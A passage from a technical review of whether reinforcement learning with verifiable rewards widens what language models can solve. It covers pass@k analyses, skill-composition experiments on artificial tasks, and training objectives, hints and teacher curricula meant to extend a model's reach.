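Clay and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B examples of the quotation before reinforcement learning, which raised its starting rate to 42.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 100%. Without these examples, the model had failed because there was no initial success to reinforce.

They also trained a 7B model on a single AIME problem, which it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. But a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, so the model could already find the solution, and the better reward made it do so reliably. When they started instead with a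 model trained to avoid the correct answer, which succeeded in 0 of 128 attempts, partial credit improved its intermediate steps but its success rate stayed at zero.

### Headroom and the edge of competence

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial base model saw in pretraining, which makes it hard to tell whether reinforcement learning added anything. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by building the whole training pipeline themselves. They generated arithmetic word problems, such as ones about animals in a zoo, and measured difficulty by the number of operations needed. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

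Given 128 attempts per problem, the pretrained model could solve nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training on any of the ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which had no room to improve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20, which were not in the training set, with gains of up to 42%. Rewards barely improved when the training problems were easier (7 to 10 operations) or much harder (17 to 20).

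Zhang and colleagues argue that training is useful at a model's "edge of competence", on problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but can solve within many. They argue that this reconciles the conflicting studies, since pretraining already covers the standard mathematics and coding benchmarks well and leaves little room for improvement. But lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because in the longest run by Yue and colleagues, the base model failed to solve about 31% of the held-out olympiad problems in 256 attempts, and training still did not raise pass@256.

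A calculation shows how practice on 12-operation problems can help with 18-operation problems. Suppose a model gets each operation right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Its pass@128 is then 89% for 8 operations, 24% for 12 and 1% for 18. If training raises the rate per operation to 90%, pass@128 is nearly 100% at all three lengths.

Reinforcement learning did need some relevant pretraining to build on. In another experiment, the models saw zoo problems of every length in pretraining, but only two-operation problems about schools. Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths from both settings. The models did not learn to solve longer school problems when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% they learned to solve ones with as many as 20 operations. One percent of this pretraining run is still about 100 million tokens. The threshold is not a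 fixed share, since 0.1% was enough for strong transfer in a separate test where the school problems in pretraining covered all lengths.

Mid-training is a stage of next-token prediction between pretraining and reinforcement learning, on a narrower set of data. Zhang and colleagues mid-trained mostly on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations. They kept total compute fixed, counting one reinforcement-learning problem with six rollouts as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

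This advantage in reach depended on the amount of compute. With compute equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although a mixture with 20% mid-training still had the highest pass@1. The 8.4 billion tokens are close to the compute used for the original pretraining. In this setting, mid-training seems to have reduced the compute needed to reach the hard problems, but it wasn't the only way to reach them.

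### Component skills and whole solutions

The arithmetic models had every skill that an 18-operation problem needs, but they almost never put together a complete solution. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, treats these as two separate properties of a model. Full-solution support is whether the model produces complete correct solutions often enough to find them with a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is whether it can carry out each component step when told which step to take. Qu measures support by pass@k at the largest affordable k, and primitive coverage by the success rate on the weakest component. The combinations give three regimes:

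| Regime | Component skills | Whole solutions | Predicted effect of RLVR | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | present | found by sampling | large gain in pass@1, little at large k | ordinary RLVR |
| Composition-limited | present | rare or absent | no gain without some successes; with them, gains at both small and large k | examples of combined steps, easier problems first, partial credit |
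| Acquisition-limited | missing | rare or absent | little or no gain | mid-training or worked examples that teach the missing skill |

A model might also solve whole problems but fail tests of their supposed components. Qu takes this as a sign that the tests are wrong, or that the model is using a shortcut or a different method.

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu gave small models different initial training and then ran the same GRPO procedure on each. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 held-out problems:

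| Initial training | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The model that had learned F and G separately carried out each one perfectly but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because it never combined them correctly. With 100 examples that combined F and G, reinforcement learning began to help. With 300, most of the improvement was in pass@1, as expected for amplification under the scheme.

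One model, Gemma-3-1B, seemed to break the pattern. After learning F and G separately, it also solved none of the held-out problems in 64 attempts each, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu then found that before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a test on 150 problems has a 64% chance of finding no successes. A score of zero on a test set therefore doesn't show that the model has no successes for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

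The evidence for measuring component skills separately is weaker. The model trained on F and 300 combined examples scored 0% on G alone, so it would count as acquisition-limited under the scheme. Yet it sometimes used G correctly within longer sequences, and it improved a great deal. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support does not. In these experiments, whether the model ever succeeded on the training problems was the best predictor of whether RLVR would work.

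### How high the ceiling is

Making more attempts at each problem during training raises the coverage ceiling, because rarer successes turn up. But the ceiling rises slowly when solutions are long. For the model that gets 60% of operations right, training with ten times as many attempts can reach solutions only four or five operations longer. At 90% per operation, the same increase adds about 22 operations.

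The ceiling also applies only to one round of training from one base model, because the next round starts from the trained model's coverage. In the same example, the original model solves an 18-operation problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so only 0.16% of its groups of 16 are mixed. After training raises its accuracy to 90% per operation, it solves 15% of such problems on the first attempt, and 93% of its groups are mixed. Problems that were far out of reach are now at the edge of the model's competence. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring this edge again as the model improves and choosing new training problems accordingly.

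Gains from successive rounds can compound, as when a model trains repeatedly on its own best answers. A problem the model almost never solves provides almost no reward in the first round, so repeated training works on it only if there are easier problems that use the same skills. The model can also lose solutions in each round, as happened in ProRL, and the next round starts without them.

Pretraining limits later training most when a component skill is missing altogether. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning all of a model's parameters failed to add missing retrieval and reasoning skills, unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. In the paper's 8B models, the simplest two-step reasoning without written steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining. A developer can teach such a skill by returning to next-token prediction between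 rounds of reinforcement learning, but the compute required is then closer to that of pretraining than to that of a short final stage.

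## Evidence that reinforcement learning combines known skills into new ones

In Qu's experiments, RLVR did not improve most models that had learned two skills only separately. Other teams have trained models that did learn to combine skills, and these models then solved problems that their starting models almost never solved. These results are the strongest evidence that RLVR can do more than make occasional success reliable. They come from artificial tasks, in which researchers can control the skills a model has before training.

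### Combining string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function transformed a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its letters, and had a meaningless name such as func_16. The model first worked through examples with the definitions in its prompts. The team then deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce its own correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function did.

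The model then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the correct final string. It practised on one set of functions, and the tests used combinations of the others. One version of the model practised on single functions and another on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)).

Practice on single functions brought success on single-function problems to about 90%. If combining functions took no further skill, that model should have solved about 0.9², or 81%, of the pairs. It solved less than a quarter of them:

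| Functions combined | Expected from 90% per function | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | below 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | near 0% | 27% |
| 4 | 66% | near 0% | about 15% |

Practice on pairs of functions also raised success on combinations of three and four, which had been about 5% and 1%. The skill transferred only partly, however. A 64% success rate on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, so full transfer would have given 51% on three functions and 41% on four.

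The team also used another language model to classify the answers to three-function problems. Before the model practised on pairs of functions, more than half of its answers ignored the combination and dealt with only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, none ignored the combination, and most of the remaining errors came from carrying out a single function incorrectly. The training had mainly taught the model to work through nested functions in order.

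Next-token training on the same pairs did much worse. The researchers used rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts the problems and then trains to reproduce its correct solutions. After several rounds, the model solved 15% of the test pairs and never more than 2.6% of the three-function problems.

The new skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown, but had never practised it with reinforcement learning, solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Practice on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and practice that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model that had practised string pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

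Yuan and colleagues then compared pass@k before and after training. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in the studies of mathematics benchmarks. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. This growth shows only that the starting model's success rates were very low, though Yuan and colleagues take it as clear evidence of a new skill. For example, if training raises a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the lead grows from 0.1 points with one attempt to 63 points with 1,024, and closes only after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

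### A grammar with known pretraining data

Llama's pretraining data probably included a lot of code with nested functions, so reinforcement learning may have amplified a pattern the model had already learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves.

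The artificial language has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three short strings. If b can expand into dff, then dff can contract to b. In pretraining, the model saw long chains of random expansions and contractions that applied one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, it received a string expanded from a single letter and had to contract it back to that letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an answer could earn the reward even if the steps in between were invalid.

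Each solution had to fit into 256 tokens. A solution that applied one rule at a time would fit on the easiest problems but would be one to four steps too long on the others, so the model needed shortcuts for those. One kind, which the paper calls a macro, merges successive steps. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go straight from bae to a. Another kind applies two independent rules at once. Neither kind appeared in the pretraining data.

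The pretrained model had up to 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level:

| Steps over the limit | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 1 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 3 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems from the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easier levels. The pretrained model failed all 32,768 attempts on those two levels, so its average success rate there was below about 1 in 11,000, with 95% confidence. With a higher token limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time. But it failed on 6 of the 16 problems where such a solution fit within the limit, so problems needing longer solutions would probably have been difficult too.

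The shortcuts appeared in stages. At first, the model mostly got better at applying single rules. Macros started to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about iteration 12,500. Shortcuts that applied independent rules together came even later. By the end of training, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

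Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, most of them invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats failures. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the advantages for the shortcut sum to 2 − 3 = −1 and it becomes less common. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successes, including the two that contain the shortcut.

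Pretraining still determined whether the shortcuts emerged. When contractions were rare in the pretraining data, the model never reliably developed the shortcuts. Adding more contractions helped only if they came in unbroken runs. The model apparently had to see several contractions in a row before it could learn to merge them.

The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. Initial training taught the model to remove one logic gate at a time. On 160 circuits where this method would take too long, the starting model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of them with 16 attempts, and an automatic check confirmed every step. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required, correctly simplifying 7 of the 9 circuits where it was useful. It did not use a second, structurally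 different shortcut on any of the 11 circuits where it applied.

### Which combinations are hard

The string functions always form a chain, but skills can also combine in other shapes. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on puzzles with up to six. The results for the 1.5B model, with 32 attempts per puzzle, were:

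| Numbers in the puzzle | Solved at least once, before | Solved at least once, after | All 32 attempts correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 0% | 93% | 60% |
| 5 | 2% | 68% | 13% |
| 6 | 1% | 41% | 0% |

The model's ability to solve puzzles carried over to larger ones much better than its reliability did. It solved 68% of five-number puzzles at least once, but only 13% every time.

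Among puzzles of the same size, difficulty depended on the shape of the solution. The easiest four-number solutions were balanced, such as (A + B) × (C − D), where each half is a small calculation. The hardest had a single number on the left and a long calculation on the right, such as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. Among the 1.5B model's answers whose last operation was division, 88% of the balanced ones were correct, compared with 77% of those with the longer part first and 61% of those with the longer part last.

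Park and colleagues attribute this difference to the order in which the model writes an expression. To write "8 ÷", the model must choose division before working out what to divide by. When the operator always came first, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))), the model had to plan ahead for both operands, and the difference between left-heavy and right-heavy solutions mostly disappeared. Supervised training on ready-made answers produced the opposite order of difficulty for four-number puzzles, so the puzzles themselves don't explain the difference.

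The team also removed the form A/B + C and 14 related forms from the training puzzles, then gave the model 10,240 attempts at puzzles that required each form. With training, correct uses of A/B + C/D rose from 24 to 7,159, and correct uses of A/(B + C) + D rose from 0 to 619. The starting model had occasionally written this second form, but never on a puzzle that required it, because it could not recognize when the form would work.

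### When practice does not lead to combination

Practicing skills separately is usually not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the training, which never rewarded combining the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a sorted tree. Practice on single operations did little for sequences of operations, while practice on sequences improved both.

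Rewarding combinations doesn't always work either. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) taught a 1.5B model to solve single arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. The model improved substantially if its initial training had included chains of two, and not at all otherwise. Ma and Anand (*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, 2026) had models write programs that transform grids of numbers. A model that had seen only one-operation programs still solved none of the two-operation tasks after GRPO. For models that had seen suitable two-operation examples, GRPO added 2.1 points with 64 attempts and nothing detectable with 256 or more. GRPO did not help with deeper programs.

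Krishnamurthy and colleagues say their result is in tension with the string-function study. Differences between the starting models may explain this. Llama already solved about 5% of three-function problems before practising pairs, so it probably solved some pairs too, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. The grid model had none, and the arithmetic model began its reinforcement learning on longer chains. Qu's results also fit this explanation.

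A reward for the final answer can teach a model which steps to combine only if wrong combinations usually give wrong answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that under this kind of condition, the number of training iterations needed can grow as slowly as the square of the number of steps. In the paper's contrasting example, a parity problem, every wrong combination gives the right answer half the time, so a right answer gives almost no information about which steps were correct.

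### Whether the combination was already there

A defender of the sharpening account can reply that the starting model already gave each of these combinations some small probability, and that training only raised it. How convincing this reply is depends on how small that probability was.

The objection has force if the model succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts before training. A user with a verifier would then have a 64% chance of finding a solution in 1,024 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. Training on 10,000 such problems, with 16 attempts at each, would also produce about 160 successes to reinforce. Calling the result a new skill would exaggerate what training added.

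The reply becomes empty when a solution needs many steps that the model rarely gets right. With independent steps, the average number of attempts per success is:

| Success rate per step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |
| 0.3 | 11 | 412 | 169,000 | 29 billion |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces the average number of attempts needed to find a two-step solution from 11 to about one, which is ordinary sharpening. For a 20-step solution, the number falls from 29 billion to eight. Nobody could have found that solution by sampling from the starting model. For the same reason, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) calls plain RLVR on full-length problems hopeless for a model that is competent only at short blocks of reasoning.

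The experiments fall between these extremes. The objection applies to the three-function string problems, which the starting model solved about 5% of the time, and to A/B + C in Countdown, which it used correctly in 1.2% of attempts. The objection is much weaker for A/(B + C) + D, which the model never used correctly in 10,240 attempts, and for the hardest grammar problems. The starting rates for these two are known only to be below roughly 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 11,000, so no experiment here establishes a rate of one in a billion.

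*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes each step more reliable, which lets the model complete long solutions. Its example is a five-step problem with a success rate of 0.3 per step, or 0.24% overall. The paper treats this as producing no successes in 128 attempts, but the chance of at least one is 27%. The argument works better with ten steps, where that chance is below 0.1%.

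On this account, making each step more reliable and extending the range of problems the model can solve are the same process. This explains much of the gain on longer problems, but not all of the evidence. The Llama model that was right on 90% of single functions still failed on most pairs, so reliable steps were not enough. In the grammar, a macro replaces several steps with one that never occurred in pretraining. The pretrained model must have occasionally written such shortcuts by accident, or there would have been nothing to reinforce, but it learned from the reward to use them correctly across many problems.

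### From small puzzles to frontier models

These experiments show that RLVR can teach a model to combine skills, but not how often it does so in frontier models. The researchers chose tasks in which the model had learned each skill but had little or no practice in combining them, and a program could generate any number of problems at the right difficulty. A frontier model's pretraining data already contains many common combinations, which leaves fewer for reinforcement learning to add. Yuan and colleagues also note that skills in real reasoning have less clear boundaries than their string functions.

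Similar checks on ordinary mathematics have mostly found abilities the starting model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5B model got right only after a short training run. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Shan Yang looked for reasoning steps that appeared in a trained model's correct solution but not in a failed attempt by its starting model. Nine of the ten such steps that held up on human review also appeared in other samples from the starting model. Both checks used small models, and the first used easy problems, so they don't rule out that longer training on harder tasks could produce new combinations.

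The puzzles also don't show that new combinations become dependable. After training on two-function problems, Llama solved 27% of the three-function problems on a single attempt. At that rate, an agent that needed ten successes in a row would get them in about two of every million runs.

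## Training methods designed to widen reach

Ordinary RLVR has widened reach on some artificial puzzles but rarely on standard mathematics benchmarks, so several teams have changed the training. Some reward a group of attempts together instead of each attempt separately, some push the model to try different approaches, and some add solutions from a stronger model. A method widens reach only if it raises pass@k at large k above the base model's. Improving on ordinary RLVR is not enough, because ordinary RLVR often scores below the base model at large k.

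### Rewarding the group

Ordinary RLVR maximizes a problem's success rate, p, while a pass@k objective maximizes 1 − (1 − p)^k. Write ∇p for the gradient of p, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises p fastest. By the chain rule:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

On any single problem, the ordinary and pass@k objectives push the model in the same direction but with different force. Pass@k multiplies the ordinary push by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With k = 8, this weight is about 7.46 at p = 0.01 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that the factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, so a success counts for less when another attempt is likely to succeed too. Before any rescaling of advantages, ordinary training pushes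 about 25 times as hard on a problem with p = 0.5 as on one with p = 0.01, whereas pass@8 training pushes nearly five times as hard on the harder problem as on the easier one.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) turns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, into a rule for rewarding rollouts. With n rollouts, each correct one gets k/n. Each wrong one gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the other rollouts, picked at random, include a success. If one of 16 rollouts succeeds and k = 8, the correct one gets 0.5 and the others get 0.23. If eight succeed, the correct ones still get 0.5 but the wrong ones get 0.4999, so the model learns almost nothing from the difference.

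They trained models with this rule and compared them with models trained on ordinary rewards (k = 1). All figures are percentages on held-out problems:

| Model and task | pass@1, k = 1 | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@16, k = 1 | pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
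| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |

On mathematics and code, training with the pass@8 objective lowered first-try success by a few points but raised success within 16 attempts by more. Starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps removed the loss at pass@1 and kept a gain at every larger k tested. Walder and Karkhanis also trained Gemma2-9B on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. Ordinary training stalled there, and the model solved only 12% of its training puzzles even once, compared with 84% under the pass@8 objective. These results compare trained models with one another at no more than 16 attempts, so they don't show whether any of them could solve problems that the base model could not.

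Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximize log p instead. Its gradient is ∇p/p, which gives a problem with p = 0.01 fifty times the weight of one with p = 0.5. It is also a mixture of pass@k gradients for every k:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

With N rollouts, MaxRL approximates the first N terms, which add up to a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. For 16 rollouts, the weight is 14.9 at p = 0.01, 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 1.1 at p = 0.9. The pass@8 weight at p = 0.9 is less than one millionth, so pass@8 training gives almost no weight to problems the model usually solves, while MaxRL continues to improve the model on them. The change takes one line of code, which divides each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. A single success among 16 rollouts then gets an advantage of 15 instead of 3.87.

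In the earlier example, strategy A solves 90% of the problems and strategy B solves the other 10%. Ordinary training eventually puts all the probability on A, so pass@1 and pass@256 both end at 90%. Maximizing the average of log p ends with 90% on A and 10% on B, so pass@1 is 82% and pass@256 stays at practically 100%. Maximizing pass@8 ends with 58% on A and 42% on B, for a pass@1 of only 56%. Both objectives preserve the ability to solve the problems that need B, but they give a lower pass@1 than ordinary training, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires, and neither creates a third strategy. In a real model, they can still raise pass@k above the base model's by making rare successes more frequent. For example, raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 on a problem raises pass@256 from 23% to 92%.

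Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They tested each on four benchmarks, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem on the two hardest. In seven of the eight comparisons, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO, while GRPO did relatively worse at large k. This is the best evidence here that changing only the reward can widen reach. But Tajwar and colleagues also describe the result at very high k as "little to no degradation", which suggests some of the gains over the base model are small.

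Yu (2025), in *Pass@K Metric for RLVR*, objects that the larger weight doesn't help on the problems that matter most. The weight approaches k as p approaches zero, but when every attempt in a group fails, there is no signal to multiply. MaxRL makes no update then either. Yu adds that pass@k gives the model no new direction to search in. That is true for each problem separately, but the model shares parameters across problems, so reweighting the problems changes the combined update, as the two-strategy example shows. The objection about all-failure groups still holds, and a method that avoids it has to change which attempts the model makes.

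### Steering exploration

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces NudgeRL, which adds a hint naming a technique, such as "Generating functions", to the prompt for about half of the rollouts. If the hint raises the model's use of that technique from one in 1,000 attempts to one in 20, training has many more examples of it to learn from. Because users won't supply hints, a second term in the training objective makes the successful hinted solutions more likely in response to the plain question.

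A small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote two hints per problem, and nobody checked them. It doesn't have to be able to solve the problems. On a sample of 200 training problems, it failed about a third in all of 16 attempts. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and averaged pass@1 over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Rollouts per problem | Average pass@1 | Tokens used (millions) |
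|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.2% | – |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9% | 9.0 |

NudgeRL matched the best GRPO run with a fifth of the tokens and about a third of the computation. The variety of the hints seems to have mattered more than their quality. Average pass@1 on four of the benchmarks was 59.8% with random hints, 55.7% for GRPO with no hints, and 55.2% when Lee and colleagues used only the two hints per problem that had helped the untrained model most.

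In one geometry problem, the GRPO model failed all 32 attempts and tried the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from its corners, only once. The NudgeRL model used the formula far more often and solved the problem six times. NudgeRL also beat GRPO with 8 rollouts at every number of attempts tested. Because this comparison is with GRPO and not the base model, it doesn't establish that NudgeRL widened reach. The experiment does establish that NudgeRL can reach a given level of first-try success with less compute.

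### Solutions from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model to reproduce solutions written by a stronger teacher model. Yue and colleagues found that, unlike RLVR, it can raise pass@k at every k. This makes distillation the most direct way to widen reach, but the comparison is uneven because RLVR learns only from the model's own attempts.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separated the reasoning patterns a teacher's solutions contribute, such as checking a result or backtracking, from the knowledge they contribute that the smaller model lacks. They compared two distilled models. One was a public DeepSeek release, distilled from about 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses. They trained the other themselves, using the teacher's solutions only for questions that the base model could already answer. Both models succeeded much more often on the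 first try than before distillation, but only the DeepSeek release solved meaningfully more problems over many attempts. The model that had learned only reasoning patterns improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest, much as models do after RLVR.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens reach only when it adds knowledge. Their experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest, because they inferred that the DeepSeek data contained new knowledge, and the amount and variety of that data may explain part of the difference.

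Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5B base model on its own correct solutions, which raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training the base model instead on correct solutions from its RLVR-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, almost matching the RLVR model's 74.8%. Reinforcement learning had therefore produced better solutions to learn from, although it hadn't increased the number of problems the model could solve.

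Training on correct answers from outside the model can also do harm. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, trained models on multiple-choice logic questions. Training Llama-3.1-8B on its own correct responses to questions it had missed at first but solved within eight samples raised first-try accuracy on one benchmark from 50.3% to 62.6%. Using the same training budget on known answers to questions that sampling had not solved lowered accuracy. They measured first-try success, not reach, but the result suggests that a model may gain little from an answer far beyond what it can work out.

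### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues combine a small amount of distillation with reinforcement learning. The model first tries each training problem up to 256 times to measure how many attempts it needs. A teacher model then writes solutions to a few problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and to a few that it doesn't solve in 256. The model trains on these solutions, then trains with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. They measure the model again after each round so that the next round can use harder problems.

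They ran three rounds on each of five models, with 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round. The table gives the change in pass@256 from the base model, in percentage points, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

| Model | Teacher solutions, all rounds | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 103 | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | +14.1 | +17.0 |
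| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60 | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 70 | +2.0 | +5.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. They no longer solved 38 problems that the base models had solved. Unlike the models Wu and colleagues examined, the curriculum-trained models gained far more problems than they lost.

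The size of the gain is uncertain because the two AIME sets make up two-thirds of the average but have only 30 problems each. The mean gain on the 500 MATH problems was 5.5 points. The pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also imply that the base model failed 53 problems, but the reported count of unsolved problems is 86.

Some of the base scores look too low. The DeepSeek model had already learned to reason from a much stronger one, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only five of the 30 in 256 attempts. Many of its answers may have been cut off at the token limit, or the checker may not have recognized them. If so, learning to finish an answer and mark it clearly would raise pass@256 without any new reasoning. That might also explain why ordinary RLVR, with no teacher, gained 14 points on Qwen3-8B.

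Cai and colleagues compared only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the complete method, so their results don't show how much of the 9.8 points is due to the teacher. Measuring the separate contributions would require one run with the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning, and another with all three rounds but no teacher.

The teacher's solutions could not have supplied the test answers directly, because there were too few of them and they covered different problems. They could have taught general habits, because the teacher was instructed to check its work halfway, consider a second method and put the final answer in a box. By Kim and colleagues' account, habits alone should not widen reach. But at least half of each model's teacher solutions were for problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts, so the solutions may also have added knowledge.

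A few examples can also be enough to get reinforcement learning started, as in the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues. The effect on Cai and colleagues' training problems was weaker. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on teacher solutions to 40 problems it was failing at the time, the number of training problems it could not solve in 256 attempts fell only from 61 to 51.

If the teacher does account for most of the gain, the method needs a teacher that can already solve problems beyond the model's reach. Such a teacher is easy to find for an 8B model, but a developer training the strongest model available would need solutions written by people, or help that doesn't require a solution, such as Lee and colleagues' hints.

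## What more reinforcement-learning compute buys

A developer without a better method or a stronger teacher can still train for longer. How much that helps was largely guesswork until *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training also took about 100,000 GPU-hours, on older chips, which was 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

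### A curve that levels off

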